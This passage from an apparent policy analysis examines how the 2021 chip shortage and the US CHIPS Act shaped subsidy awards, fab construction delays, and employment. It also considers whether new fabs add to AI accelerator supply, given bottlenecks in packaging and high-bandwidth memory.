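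The Commerce Department used the shortage to justify the funding. Its survey had found that the trouble was in chips made with older processes, and it concluded that Congress must pass the funding. In its 2022 briefing, it told members about lost car production and higher prices, then asked for more than $50 billion to speed up "domestic leading-edge semiconductor production". It admitted in the same document that fabs take years to build and that there was no quick fix. This need not have been dishonest, because the department argued that a fairly small disruption had already cost a great deal and that losing access to foreign chips altogether would be far worse. It used the shortage to illustrate that larger danger, which the funding was designed to address.

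Sanders argued that chipmakers got the money because they paid for influence, and said the industry had spent $19 million on lobbying so far in 2022. Lobbying can explain why the companies got a say in the terms, but not why the bill passed that year, since they had asked for help before. Rivalry with China, rather than lobbying, explains why Republicans who disliked subsidies supported the bill. Rinehart and Kirchhoff also conclude that a bipartisan majority for so much spending became possible when supporters presented the bill as a way to counter China.

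Fear of China seems to have produced the plan, and the shortage helped turn it into a funded program, probably sooner than would otherwise have happened. The precedent is therefore weaker evidence of what a shortage can do. If Congress would have found the money in 2024 anyway, the shortage brought the subsidies forward by two years but did not cause the whole $39 billion. TSMC's first Arizona fab would have been built without the shortage. The finished plan also mattered, because without a written bill and an authorized program, Congress would have had to produce both first. That took most of a year in this case, even with 96 senators in favor.

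### Mature chips ran short, and the leading edge got the money

The law required the Commerce Department to address weaknesses in the supply of chips "across a diverse range of technology and process nodes". By the end of January 2025, the department had awarded $30.7 billion for commercial projects, according to its inspector general's report, *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* (Commerce OIG, 2025).

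| Purpose | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | $18.1 billion | 59% |
| Leading-edge memory | $6.1 billion | 20% |
| Current-generation and mature chips | $3.2 billion | 10% |
| Wafers, materials and equipment | $1.5 billion | 5% |
| Advanced packaging | $1.5 billion | 5% |
| Workforce training | $0.3 billion | 1% |

A separate $3 billion went to Intel to make leading-edge chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Including it would raise the share of leading-edge logic to 63 percent.

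The chips that had run short thus got about a tenth of the money. Part of that came from a $2 billion fund for mature chips, which Senators Gary Peters and Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the main car-making state, wrote into the bill. In a letter to congressional leaders, *Peters, Stabenow Urge Congressional Leadership to Address Semiconductor Chip Crisis*, they asked their colleagues not to remove the fund during negotiations with the House. The fund is the clearest effect the shortage had on the law, and it made up 4 percent of the $52 billion.

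Cost explains some of the imbalance. Rinehart and Kirchhoff put the price of an advanced logic fab at $20 billion to $40 billion, and that of a new fab using 1990s technology at $700 million to $1.3 billion, so the same money builds many more of the older fabs. The split is less extreme by number of projects, nearly 40 percent of which GAO counts as leading-edge logic. The tax credit is also open to every kind of chip factory, so makers of mature chips received more help than the awards show. But cost can't explain all of the imbalance, because the $18.1 billion for leading-edge logic could have paid the entire cost of at least 13 of the older fabs. The department favored leading-edge logic because it wanted the United States to make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from none in 2022.

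This choice supports the argument that a supply shock could speed up AI. The shortage mostly spared AI hardware, yet it led to spending on the kinds of logic and memory that accelerators need. If the government had responded to the shortage of car chips by funding only fabs for car chips, AI would have gained very little. The largest single project on the inspector general's list, at $6.5 billion, is TSMC's group of three Arizona fabs, which is listed as focused on chips for machine learning and AI. Advanced packaging, which is needed to turn those chips into accelerators, got one-twentieth of the total.

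The same facts make the response to the next shock harder to predict. If subsidies depend on what officials already fear and what companies already want to build, then the type of chip that runs short is a weak predictor of which fabs get built. In 2022, officials' fears happened to favor chips useful for AI. A future Congress might worry more about chips for cars, power grids or weapons, many of which are mature. The Congressional Research Service has already suggested that Congress consider more support for mature chips, since TSMC and other large producers plan to make fewer of them.

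Congress also did not pass the law mainly for AI's sake. Reed mentioned AI in 2020 only in a list with 5G, cloud computing and self-driving vehicles. Young went further in 2022 and warned that China planned to win the AI race, but he presented this as part of a wider contest that included quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. Cornyn now puts AI in the headline, in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (2026). This is evidence about what could win support for chip subsidies in 2026, when AI is a much larger industry, but weak evidence about why Congress acted four years earlier.

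### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The European Commission proposed its own Chips Act in February 2022, pointing to factories that the shortage had forced to close. The law took effect in September 2023. Most of its headline sum of €43 billion comes from national governments and companies, and only €3.3 billion comes from the EU budget. It aims to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. The Commission had announced that target in March 2021, so the ambition came before the worst of the shortage, as it did in the United States.

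Japan's response came closest to addressing the shortage itself. In December 2021 its parliament passed a law to subsidize chip factories, with an initial fund of ¥617 billion, or about $5.4 billion at the time. The government cited economic security and the need to supply Japanese industry. Up to ¥476 billion went to a TSMC fab in Kumamoto, built with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, to make the older kinds of chips used in cameras and cars. This money may also end up helping advanced chipmaking. TSMC is now building an advanced fab next to the first one, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the trained workers and good local relationships from the earlier project may have influenced the decision. Japan has also committed much larger sums to Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips.

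South Korea's parliament raised the tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 8 to 15 percent in March 2023, during a global glut of memory chips that had cut the country's chip exports by more than a third in a year. The finance ministry expected the change to save companies about 3.6 trillion won ($2.8 billion) in taxes in 2024. The government said it worried that Korean companies would fall behind rivals in countries with generous subsidies, including the United States. Evidently, another country's subsidies can be enough reason for a government to support its chipmakers, even without a shortage. If the shortage did bring the American law forward, it may have brought part of Korea's forward too.

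## Audits and project records: what was built, and how long it took

When the chip shortage eased in mid-2023, the American fabs that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron had announced were still under construction or being planned. Since then, auditors have tracked the Commerce Department's payments under the CHIPS Act, and the companies have revised their opening dates, some more than once.

### What the government paid for

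In August 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 49 projects at 24 companies, with about $31.7 billion in direct funding, or 89 percent of the money available for commercial projects. Thirty-three of the projects involve making chips, and the others produce materials or test and package chips.

The department added nine of these projects after July 2025, and they will do little for AI. Five belong to USA Rare Earth, which is opening a mine in Texas and expanding metal and magnet plants in Oklahoma and South Carolina. Two other companies received money for a metal refinery and a magnet plant, and Bosch and Powerex for power semiconductors, which control electric current rather than perform computations. The first awards went mainly to leading-edge fabs, but by 2026 the department was spending part of the same fund on metals.

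By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. But $7.865 billion of the payments went to Intel, on terms that no other company had. Excluding Intel, the department had paid about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion it had awarded, or 22 percent. Nearly all of that $5.2 billion went to 11 companies that had reached a total of 24 milestones, such as completing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. Companies have to finance the work themselves until they reach a milestone, so the 22 percent understates how much of the work they have done.

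GAO found that the companies had reached all 24 milestones by their due dates, but only about half by their anticipated dates. The anticipated date is when the company expects to finish, and there is usually a later due date, after which it loses the payment. Of the 125 remaining milestones, nine were already past their anticipated dates.

The department can also postpone completion dates. It let one company finish two projects two years later than agreed so that the company could add another that would open sooner. GAO doesn't name the company, but it is probably Micron, whose New York fab was delayed by about two years.

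### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

Intel won its award in November 2024 for six projects. Its original agreement, like those of other companies, tied the money to milestones. In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged the funding for 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, then worth $8.9 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel was to receive the remaining $5.7 billion of its fab award "as promptly as practicable" and, under separate conditions, $3.2 billion for making military chips.

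The department also removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached, and Intel no longer has to report progress on them. Under the new terms, all six projects would count as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and the department found that it already had. Intel has therefore officially finished its work under the award, although it doesn't expect its subsidized fab in Ohio to open until 2030.

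By July 2026 the government's shares were worth about $44.6 billion, five times their value at the time of the deal. The agreement discourages Intel from selling its factories, because the government may buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business. But neither the shares nor this option requires Intel to build a particular fab or make a particular number of chips. About 60 percent of the money paid out by April 2026 had therefore gone to a company that no longer owed the government any new capacity.

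### Research money that never arrived

The department canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the act's $11 billion for research. Of this, $7.4 billion was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was setting up a national semiconductor research center. In August 2025 the department declared its agreement with Natcast void, arguing that the previous administration had created the nonprofit illegally. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month. GAO estimates that the change of plan wasted at least two years of preparation and led to $64.1 million in closing costs. The department had spent $507 million on the research programs, about 5 percent of the $11 billion.

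The cancellations also affected advanced packaging. In January 2025 the department awarded $100 million each to three packaging research projects. It canceled one before paying anything, and another had received nothing by July 2026. The third stopped work after the department did not pay for milestones the project had completed over ten months.

Fab projects fared better than research. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no fab award that the government had publicly canceled or reduced. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award in June 2026, although Bosch and Powerex received theirs by mid-July. Support for the program survived a change of president, but mostly where companies already had signed contracts and large construction projects.

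### Five fabs and their delays

The response lag depends on the starting date. The table measures it from both January 2021, when the shortage was closing car plants, and August 2022, when the CHIPS Act became law. Where a company has given only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

| Fab | Announced | First planned production | Actual or latest date | Years from shortage | Years from Act | Reasons for delay |
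|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 | 3.9 | 2.3 | Too few workers to install equipment |
| TSMC Arizona, second | December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 6.6 | 5.0 | Uncertain subsidies, weak demand |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2024 | 2025, as of December 2023 | 4.5 | 2.9 | Reportedly late subsidies |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 | 9.5 | 7.9 | Weak demand |
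| Micron, New York | October 2022 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | 9.6 | 8.0 | Environmental review, labor and supplies |

TSMC's first Arizona fab had the shortest lag between the shortage and production, but TSMC had announced it before the shortage began. In July 2023 the company expected production to slip to 2025, though according to Focus Taiwan it began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, its original target year. Even this fab took four and a half years from announcement to production and opened more than a year after the shortage eased.

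Among the fabs that companies announced later, Samsung's would have been the quickest. The Congressional Research Service gives no date later than 2025 for it and does not report that production has begun, so 4.5 years is best read as a minimum. The others will take between six and a half and nearly ten years from the shortage. Counting from the Act shortens the lags by 19 months and is the fairer measure of what the subsidies did. But the time Congress took to act is part of how long a shock takes to lead to more chips.

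After the law passed, companies waited almost as long for the money. The department took six months to open applications and another ten to announce its first preliminary agreement with a company. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung received final awards in November and December 2024, more than two years after President Biden signed the law. Some companies held back while they waited for the law or the money. In January 2022, GlobalFoundries was reportedly waiting for Congress to pass the law before submitting plans for a second fab in New York. TSMC said it delayed its second Arizona fab partly because it was uncertain about its award. Several companies moved their dates in this period, though a company negotiating for a subsidy has an incentive to blame the government for delays.

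Labor problems came from a shortage of workers with particular skills. Arizona's construction unions opposed TSMC's plan to bring installers from Taiwan. The two sides settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training program and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

Demand delayed one fab and sped up another. Intel first planned to open its Ohio fab in 2025, then in 2026. In February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030, citing business needs and market demand, and that July it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. By late 2025 TSMC was planning to open its second Arizona fab in 2027 instead of 2028, because customers wanted more chips for AI.

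Micron's New York site contains more than 200 acres of wetlands that the company wanted to fill. Congress exempted some subsidized fabs from environmental review in 2024, but Micron's still needed a review. Construction began in January 2026, and opponents sued the same month. Micron, however, said it changed the opening date after looking at how long other fabs, including TSMC's in Arizona, took to build. The county government blamed shortages of labor and supplies.

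A blockade of Taiwan would remove some of these obstacles. Intel would easily find customers if buyers lost access to TSMC, and Congress could waive environmental reviews and pay companies in advance. But the labor shortage would probably get worse, because chipmakers would all compete for the same installers. Taiwanese specialists like those TSMC brought to Arizona might also be unable to leave the island.

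### How much faster is Taiwan?

Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, partly because fewer American workers have experience with them. The title of one article it cites, by Pete Singer in *Semiconductor Digest*, describes the American disadvantage as "Twice as Long, Twice as Much".

TSMC's schedules for two fabs that use the same 3-nanometer process suggest an even larger difference. In December 2022, TSMC announced that it had started building its second Arizona fab, where production should begin nearly five years later (TSMC, 2022). In October 2026, it announced an extra 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, according to *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese report on the company's investor call. It plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement.

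That comparison overstates Arizona's disadvantage. TSMC slowed the American fab while it waited for subsidies and customers. It is adding the Tainan fab to an existing manufacturing center at a time of intense demand, and it hasn't met the Tainan date yet. Construction also wasn't the only cause of the delay in Arizona. The Congressional Research Service cites a local newspaper report from April 2025 that the second fab's building was finished ahead of schedule, but TSMC planned to start moving equipment in about a year and a half later.

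The third Arizona fab is a better guide to what is possible in the United States. TSMC broke ground on it in April 2025 (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*) and plans to start installing equipment in September 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). At the second fab, TSMC expects to start production a little under a year after equipment arrives. If the third fab takes as long, it will start production in the second half of 2028, a little over three years after construction began.

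This estimate is for a company with money, customers, a prepared site and workers who have already built two fabs next door. A newcomer would take longer. Even three years is a long time in AI. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, it will grow about 20-fold during the construction of one fab. Much of the increase would come from better chips, which a new fab could also make, so the fab would not be obsolete when it opened. But its wafers would make up a much smaller share of the market than the same number would have when construction started.

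### TSMC's Arizona campus

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. On December 4, 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, broke ground on a fifth fab with President Trump and said the company was investing an additional $100 billion. Trump then put the total at $365 billion. TSMC corrected this the same day, saying that the $100 billion was the increase it had announced in July and that its official total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House nevertheless repeated the higher figure.

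Only one of the promised fabs makes chips. Chen reports that this first fab, which uses a 4-nanometer process, is increasing its output and contributing to TSMC's profits. Apple, one of its customers, gets 100 million chips a year from Arizona, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC is installing equipment in the second fab. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for that fab's first 3-nanometer output. The third fab is under construction, and TSMC was preparing the site of the fourth in July. The fifth has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

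The rest of the campus is still only planned, and descriptions of it vary. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. On its own website, TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and the research center as current plans, and says only that it intends to build "several more" fabs and additional packaging plants. Six and a half years after TSMC first announced that it would build in Arizona, one of the ten fabs in the state's count was making chips.

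The growing total of planned investment is a poor measure of future capacity, partly because companies have had political reasons to increase it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that an award of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate than the larger shares the Biden administration had agreed to. TSMC's award of about $6.5 billion was 10 percent of its $65 billion plan. The share fell below 4 percent when TSMC raised the plan to $165 billion, and it is about 2.5 percent now. Micron also got below 4 percent by promising to invest more, and the Commerce Department gave it another $275 million. Neither company gave up any of its award, and a company can promise to build in the 2030s without spending much now.

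TSMC is also still expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. 张 reports that it plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six overseas. Arizona has therefore not completely replaced growth in Taiwan, which is weak evidence that new American fabs add to the world total. But without Arizona, TSMC might have planned more plants in Taiwan, say 15.

### Would companies have built these fabs anyway?

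An audit can establish what the government paid, when a company reached a milestone and whether the payment matched the contract. GAO checked 24 milestone payments and found that 18 matched the agreed amounts and most of the other six were somewhat lower. An audit can't show what TSMC or Micron would have built without the money.

The department's procedures do not settle the question. GAO lists the criteria for choosing projects under each of the program's two calls for applications. How far a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States is listed as a criterion for materials and equipment plants, but not for chip factories. The department did try to avoid paying too much. Officials accounted for the tax credit a company expected to receive, and for 27 of the first 40 projects they negotiated agreements under which the company would share unexpectedly high profits with the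 government. These agreements were meant to stop applicants from understating their expected profits to get a larger award. The department has since dropped them for two projects.

TSMC and GlobalFoundries slowed down while they waited for federal money, which suggests that subsidies affected at least the timing. Intel received its entire award and still delayed its Ohio fab for lack of demand, so a subsidy of that size was not enough on its own to keep the project on schedule. TSMC accelerated its second Arizona fab without a larger award when AI companies wanted more chips.

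TSMC attributes the latest expansion to strong demand from American customers, while the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a January 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan. Neither mentions the 2021 chip shortage.

Even TSMC's recent decisions are not evidence of what it would do without subsidies, because the 35 percent tax credit on a single $20 billion fab is worth more than TSMC's whole direct award. Only fabs that begin construction before December 31, 2026 qualify for the credit, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline. The timing may be a coincidence, but even if TSMC was planning to build the fab anyway, the credit gave it a strong reason to start in 2026.

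## Causal studies: what the subsidies changed

Economists have begun to estimate how much of the growth in American chipmaking the CHIPS Act caused. They know far less about how much of that growth displaced fabs abroad.

### Hiring that began before the law

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) makes two comparisons using county employment records from 2015 to early 2025. The first compares 149 counties that already had a chip facility in mid-2021 with 752 counties that had at least 100 high-tech workers but no chip facility. The second compares the 83 of those 149 counties that had a fab with the 66 that did not.

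Both comparisons use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in chip employment in the first group of counties after the policy began and subtracts the change in the second group, on the assumption that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β · Treatedᵢ · Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of chip workers in county i in quarter t. The term αᵢ covers lasting differences between counties, γₜ covers changes common to all counties, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains. Treatedᵢ is 1 for the first group and Postₜ is 1 after June 2021, so β measures the effect of the policy. In their preferred version, Erten and colleagues also weighted the comparison counties to match the chip counties' earlier trend.

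Erten and colleagues found that the average county gained 110 chip jobs in the first comparison, or 12.7 percent, and 180 in the second, or 11.8 percent. Multiplying by the number of counties gives 16,390 and 14,940 jobs nationwide. National employment in the industry rose by a similar amount, from about 185,000 before the hiring began to about 203,000 after President Biden signed the law. Construction gained another 136 to 203 jobs per county. They found no consistent effect on a county's total employment or economic output.

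Companies did most of this hiring before the subsidies became law. Chip employment turned upward around June 8, 2021, when the Senate approved $52 billion for chips, and leveled off around the time Biden signed the law fourteen months later. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired because they expected the money. On May 19, 2021, the day after Chuck Schumer filed the bill, shares of chipmakers with American plants rose sharply relative to the market. In July, GlobalFoundries announced about 1,000 new jobs in New York at an event with Schumer and the commerce secretary.

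The shortage could also explain the hiring, since chipmakers with full order books need more workers. Erten and colleagues respond that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, five or six months before employment jumped, and that chip employment in Canada only recovered to its pre-pandemic level. The delay is weak evidence against this explanation, because a company may need several months to decide that a shortage will last and then find engineers.

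In a comment published with Erten and colleagues' study, the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich argues that the comparison counties barely affect the estimate. They had fewer than 3,000 chip workers between them, so subtracting their change in employment makes almost no difference. In the equation, γₜ is close to zero and β is simply the average rise in the chip counties. The records also leave out about a quarter of the country's chip workers, because the government withholds figures that might reveal a single company's employment. Chodorow-Reich therefore compared the chip industry with other high-tech industries nationwide, and found that chip employment did grow unusually fast from May 2021.

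The German data are harder for the study to explain. Germany's statistics office sometimes reclassifies plants from one industry to another, which makes the figures jump. Chodorow-Reich found that, with those jumps removed, German chip employment followed nearly the same path as American chip employment, staying flat in 2019 and 2020 and then rising from the spring of 2021 through 2022. The CHIPS Act can hardly have caused hiring in Germany, but a worldwide shortage could have. German companies may, however, have expected subsidies too, since the European Commission had announced its own chip production target in March 2021.

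The rise in share prices isn't proof that the subsidies led companies to build more, because investors will pay more for a company that is about to receive a subsidy even if it plans to build nothing extra.

Chodorow-Reich also suggests that the shortage and the subsidies may both have been necessary. The shortage meant chipmakers had to expand somewhere, and the prospect of subsidies led them to do it in the United States. If so, the shock increased chipmaking, and the government's response only determined where it took place. At a Brookings discussion of the study, John Sabelhaus asked whether the act had reduced chip employment abroad, but the published summary includes no answer.

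### Jobs are a poor measure of chip output

In a second comment on the study, Pinelopi Goldberg points out that the industry had lost almost all of the new jobs by February 2025. The decline coincided with layoffs at Intel, which had won the largest award. So American chip employment was falling as TSMC's first Arizona fab started commercial production.

Chipmaking depends more on machines than on workers, and a fab can raise output with few extra staff by installing equipment or improving its yield. The people hired in 2021 could not have been running subsidized fabs, because none existed yet. Erten and colleagues suggest that some of them increased production at existing plants, some planned new ones, and some were specialists companies wanted to hire before their rivals could. Only the first group made more chips right away. Goldberg adds that companies may have hired people to strengthen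 their bids for subsidies.

Another economist at the discussion, John Haltiwanger, had looked at early data on individual workplaces. The rise in employment seemed to come largely from fewer closures and job cuts, which raised the possibility that the act was keeping businesses open that would otherwise have failed. Keeping a fab open does preserve capacity the world would have lost. But the plants most likely to close are usually old ones, which don't make AI accelerators, and the employment records don't separate workers who make accelerators from those who make car chips.

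The comparisons also leave out any fab in a county that had no chip facility before, so they may understate the act's effect. Erten and colleagues studied jobs mainly because employment data come out first, and they don't present jobs as the best test of the policy.

Investment is a closer measure of capacity, but the available figures also have problems. Inflation-adjusted spending on all types of factory buildings rose from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024. That total includes clean-energy plants, which Congress began subsidizing heavily in the same month as chips. Capital spending by 23 American chip companies rose in 2021 and 2022, then stayed roughly flat for two years, but the list excludes TSMC and Samsung.

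A better test would follow the companies that applied for subsidies and didn't get them. By June 2024 the Commerce Department had received 92 full applications for its main program, and by the end of January 2025 it had made 19 awards. If most unsuccessful applicants built their plants anyway, the subsidies probably changed little. Erten and colleagues consider this kind of comparison promising, but the first large awards came too late to be in their data.

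### The industry's projection for 2032

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the act's effect on capacity. It projects that the United States will have 14 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2032, compared with 8 percent without the act. The consulting firm BCG produced the report with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the industry's main trade association. SIA had campaigned for the subsidies, so it had an interest in a low figure for the case without them. An earlier SIA forecast is another reason for caution. In 2021, SIA and Oxford Economics forecast that federal incentives would create 42,000 chip jobs, more than two and a half times as many as Erten and colleagues later found.

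The report estimates what would have happened without the act by extending an old trend. According to SIA's summary of the report (2024), the United States would have attracted 9 percent of the world's investment in chipmaking at the "pre-CHIPS pace", while the current forecast is 28 percent, or $646 billion out of $2.3 trillion. This method credits the act with everything that has made the United States more attractive to chipmakers since the old trend ended. For example, if a company decided to build in Arizona because its customers wanted more AI chips, the method would still attribute that investment to the act.

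Even on these figures, part of the American expansion would have happened without the act. American capacity will triple between 2022 and 2032, according to Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*. If the American share rises from 10 to 14 percent over the same period, world capacity must slightly more than double. Without the act, an 8 percent share of that larger industry would still mean 60 to 70 percent more American capacity than in 2022, or about a third of the projected increase.

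The remaining two-thirds may or may not add to total world capacity, because the same shares are consistent with two very different outcomes. The table sets projected world capacity in 2032 at 100.

| Case | United States | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the act | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Without it, if the act only relocated capacity | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Without it, if the act only added capacity | 7.5 | 86 | 93.5 |

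In both cases without the act, the United States has 8 percent of world capacity. Compared with one of these cases, the act leaves world capacity unchanged, and compared with the other, it raises world capacity by 7 percent. The effect could be larger if American subsidies led other countries to spend more, as they may have done in South Korea, or negative if the subsidies caused a glut that discouraged companies from building.

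For AI, even 7 percent is a small gain. At the recent pace of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises by 7 percent in four weeks. The projected change is much bigger for leading-edge chips, which matter more for AI than the average chip. In the same projection, the American share of capacity for advanced logic chips, those made on processes below 10 nanometers, grows from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032. If none of that capacity would have been built anywhere without the act, the world would have 39 percent more because of it, and a proportional increase in accelerators would equal a little over four months of growth. The true figure must be lower, since TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the act and some of the later fabs would otherwise have been built in Taiwan.

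### Subsidies and learning across borders

A subsidy in one country takes customers away from chipmakers elsewhere, but those chipmakers may also learn from the subsidized plants. Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure both the subsidies and the learning.

One study found 58 measures supporting chipmaking in a database of trade policies from 2010 to 2022. Most were subsidies, and the number increased markedly after 2020. China's support was large but not exceptional for the size of its market. The study also reviewed the industry's history and found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A government that wants new fabs after a shock will probably need a foreign partner willing to share its know-how.

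To estimate learning, they used the prices that chip designers reported paying for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The sellers were foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. In the model, a foundry's production cost is proportional to H^γ, where H is its experience with a given process:

H = 1 + (own output) + α × (own output on other processes) + μ × (other countries' output on this process)

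All outputs are running totals. The 2026 version of the paper estimates γ at −0.36, α at 0.18 and μ at 0.14. The value of γ implies that each doubling of experience cuts costs by about 22 percent (1 − 2^(−0.36) ≈ 0.22). When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that foundries learn nothing from other processes or other countries, the estimated reduction fell to 4.5 percent. A foundry learns about one-seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own. But foreign foundries have often made more than seven times as many wafers in total, so a foundry may gain more experience from their production than from its own.

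These estimates imply that a newcomer gains more from foreign subsidies than an established leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has made 10 million wafers on a process and a follower has made 1 million. A subsidized plant in a third country then makes another million. Leaving aside what the companies learn from other processes, the follower's costs fall by 2 percent and the leader's by 0.5 percent. TSMC is the leader for AI accelerators, so a subsidy to one of its rivals would do little to make TSMC's chips cheaper.

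A subsidized TSMC plant should help more, because the company learns most from making its own wafers. The model can't represent that case because it has only one chipmaker per country, so TSMC's Arizona fabs would count as a separate American company.

The estimates have also changed a great deal. An earlier version of the paper put the learning rate at about 8 percent with cross-border learning included. The slides *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) put it at 44 percent. The paper's current abstract no longer mentions learning rates. Every version finds that some learning crosses borders, but the amount is too uncertain to support a forecast.

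Goldberg and colleagues have not yet simulated how subsidies affect world output. They argue that, in theory, even a subsidy race could raise it, especially if chipmakers cut costs fastest when they have little experience, because several countries would then get through the expensive early stage.

Critics of the subsidies mostly object to their cost or their effect on welfare. *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), concludes that recent subsidies and tariffs have lowered global welfare. The Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* accepts that Washington's support for chipmaking shows government can help an industry grow, but "at a much higher cost than most people realize". Both criticisms could be right even if the subsidies gave the world more chips, since a government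 can easily spend more on a fab than its output is worth.

### AI demand, tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The AI boom, President Trump's tariffs and the January 2026 agreement with Taiwan came too late to explain the hiring of 2021 and early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the CHIPS Act became law. These causes are much better explanations for what companies have announced since. TSMC's plan for Arizona grew by $200 billion between 2024 and 2026, while its direct government award stayed the same. The larger tax credit may account for some of that increase, but AI demand and the threat of tariffs probably account for more.

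Of the three, only AI demand clearly raises the world total. When Nvidia orders more accelerators, TSMC has reason to build in both Taiwan and Arizona, and it is doing so. But this demand would have arrived without the 2021 shortage, so the fabs built to meet it belong in the baseline and can't count as a benefit of the shock.

A tariff on imported chips makes Arizona more attractive relative to Taiwan, but it also raises prices for American buyers, who may then buy fewer chips. It probably moves production and, if anything, reduces the total. The January agreement, under which Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in the United States, also mainly affects where chips are made. Some of that money may pay for fabs that would not otherwise exist anywhere, but AI demand is so strong that the companies had good reason to build most of the fabs anyway. A government that answered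 the next shock with tariffs and investment agreements could therefore reshore a lot of production while adding very little to total capacity.

These later causes will also make the 2032 projection hard to check. If the United States reaches 14 percent, supporters of the CHIPS Act, tariffs and the Taiwan agreement will all be able to claim credit, and the pre-2022 trend won't show who is right.

Subsidies are least likely to add capacity when demand is strongest. In a boom, chipmakers already want to expand as fast as they can get equipment, and ASML can build only so many of the EUV machines that leading-edge fabs need. If those machines are the bottleneck, sending one to a fab in Arizona delays a fab in Tainan. In a slump, equipment makers have spare capacity, and a subsidy can pay for a fab that nobody would otherwise have built. A blockade of Taiwan would create boom conditions everywhere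 else. Chipmakers could send machines meant for Taiwan to other countries, but the supply of equipment would still limit how fast world capacity could grow, however much governments spent on fabs.

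## Supply-chain data: do new fabs become AI compute?

Lithography machines are only one possible limit on the supply of AI accelerators. Each accelerator needs processor dies from a leading-edge fab, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and time on an advanced packaging line. A surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another, so output equals the smallest of three numbers:

A = min(L, M, P)

Here L is the number of accelerators the world can make processors for each year, M is the number it can make memory for, and P is the number it can package. If L is 10 million, M is 8 million and P is 6 million, the world gets 6 million accelerators a year. A new logic fab would raise L but not output. A new packaging plant would raise output, but only to 8 million, where memory would become the limit.

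A subsidized fab therefore increases AI compute only if it adds capacity at the supply-chain step that is scarcest when the fab opens, several years after officials approve the subsidy.

### The scarcest step keeps changing

Epoch AI estimated how much of each component the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. Fabs make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before. Epoch AI therefore compared the amount of each component used with supply from the matching months instead of the calendar year.

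| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers (3 to 5 nanometers) | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

The packaging estimate relies on industry analysts because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, and the memory estimate relies on Micron's figures for the size of the market. Both could be off by a fair amount, but not by enough to close the gap between 12 percent and 90 percent. On these numbers, an extra logic fab would have added almost nothing to AI compute in 2025. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they couldn't get more packaging or HBM that way because they were already buying nearly all of both.

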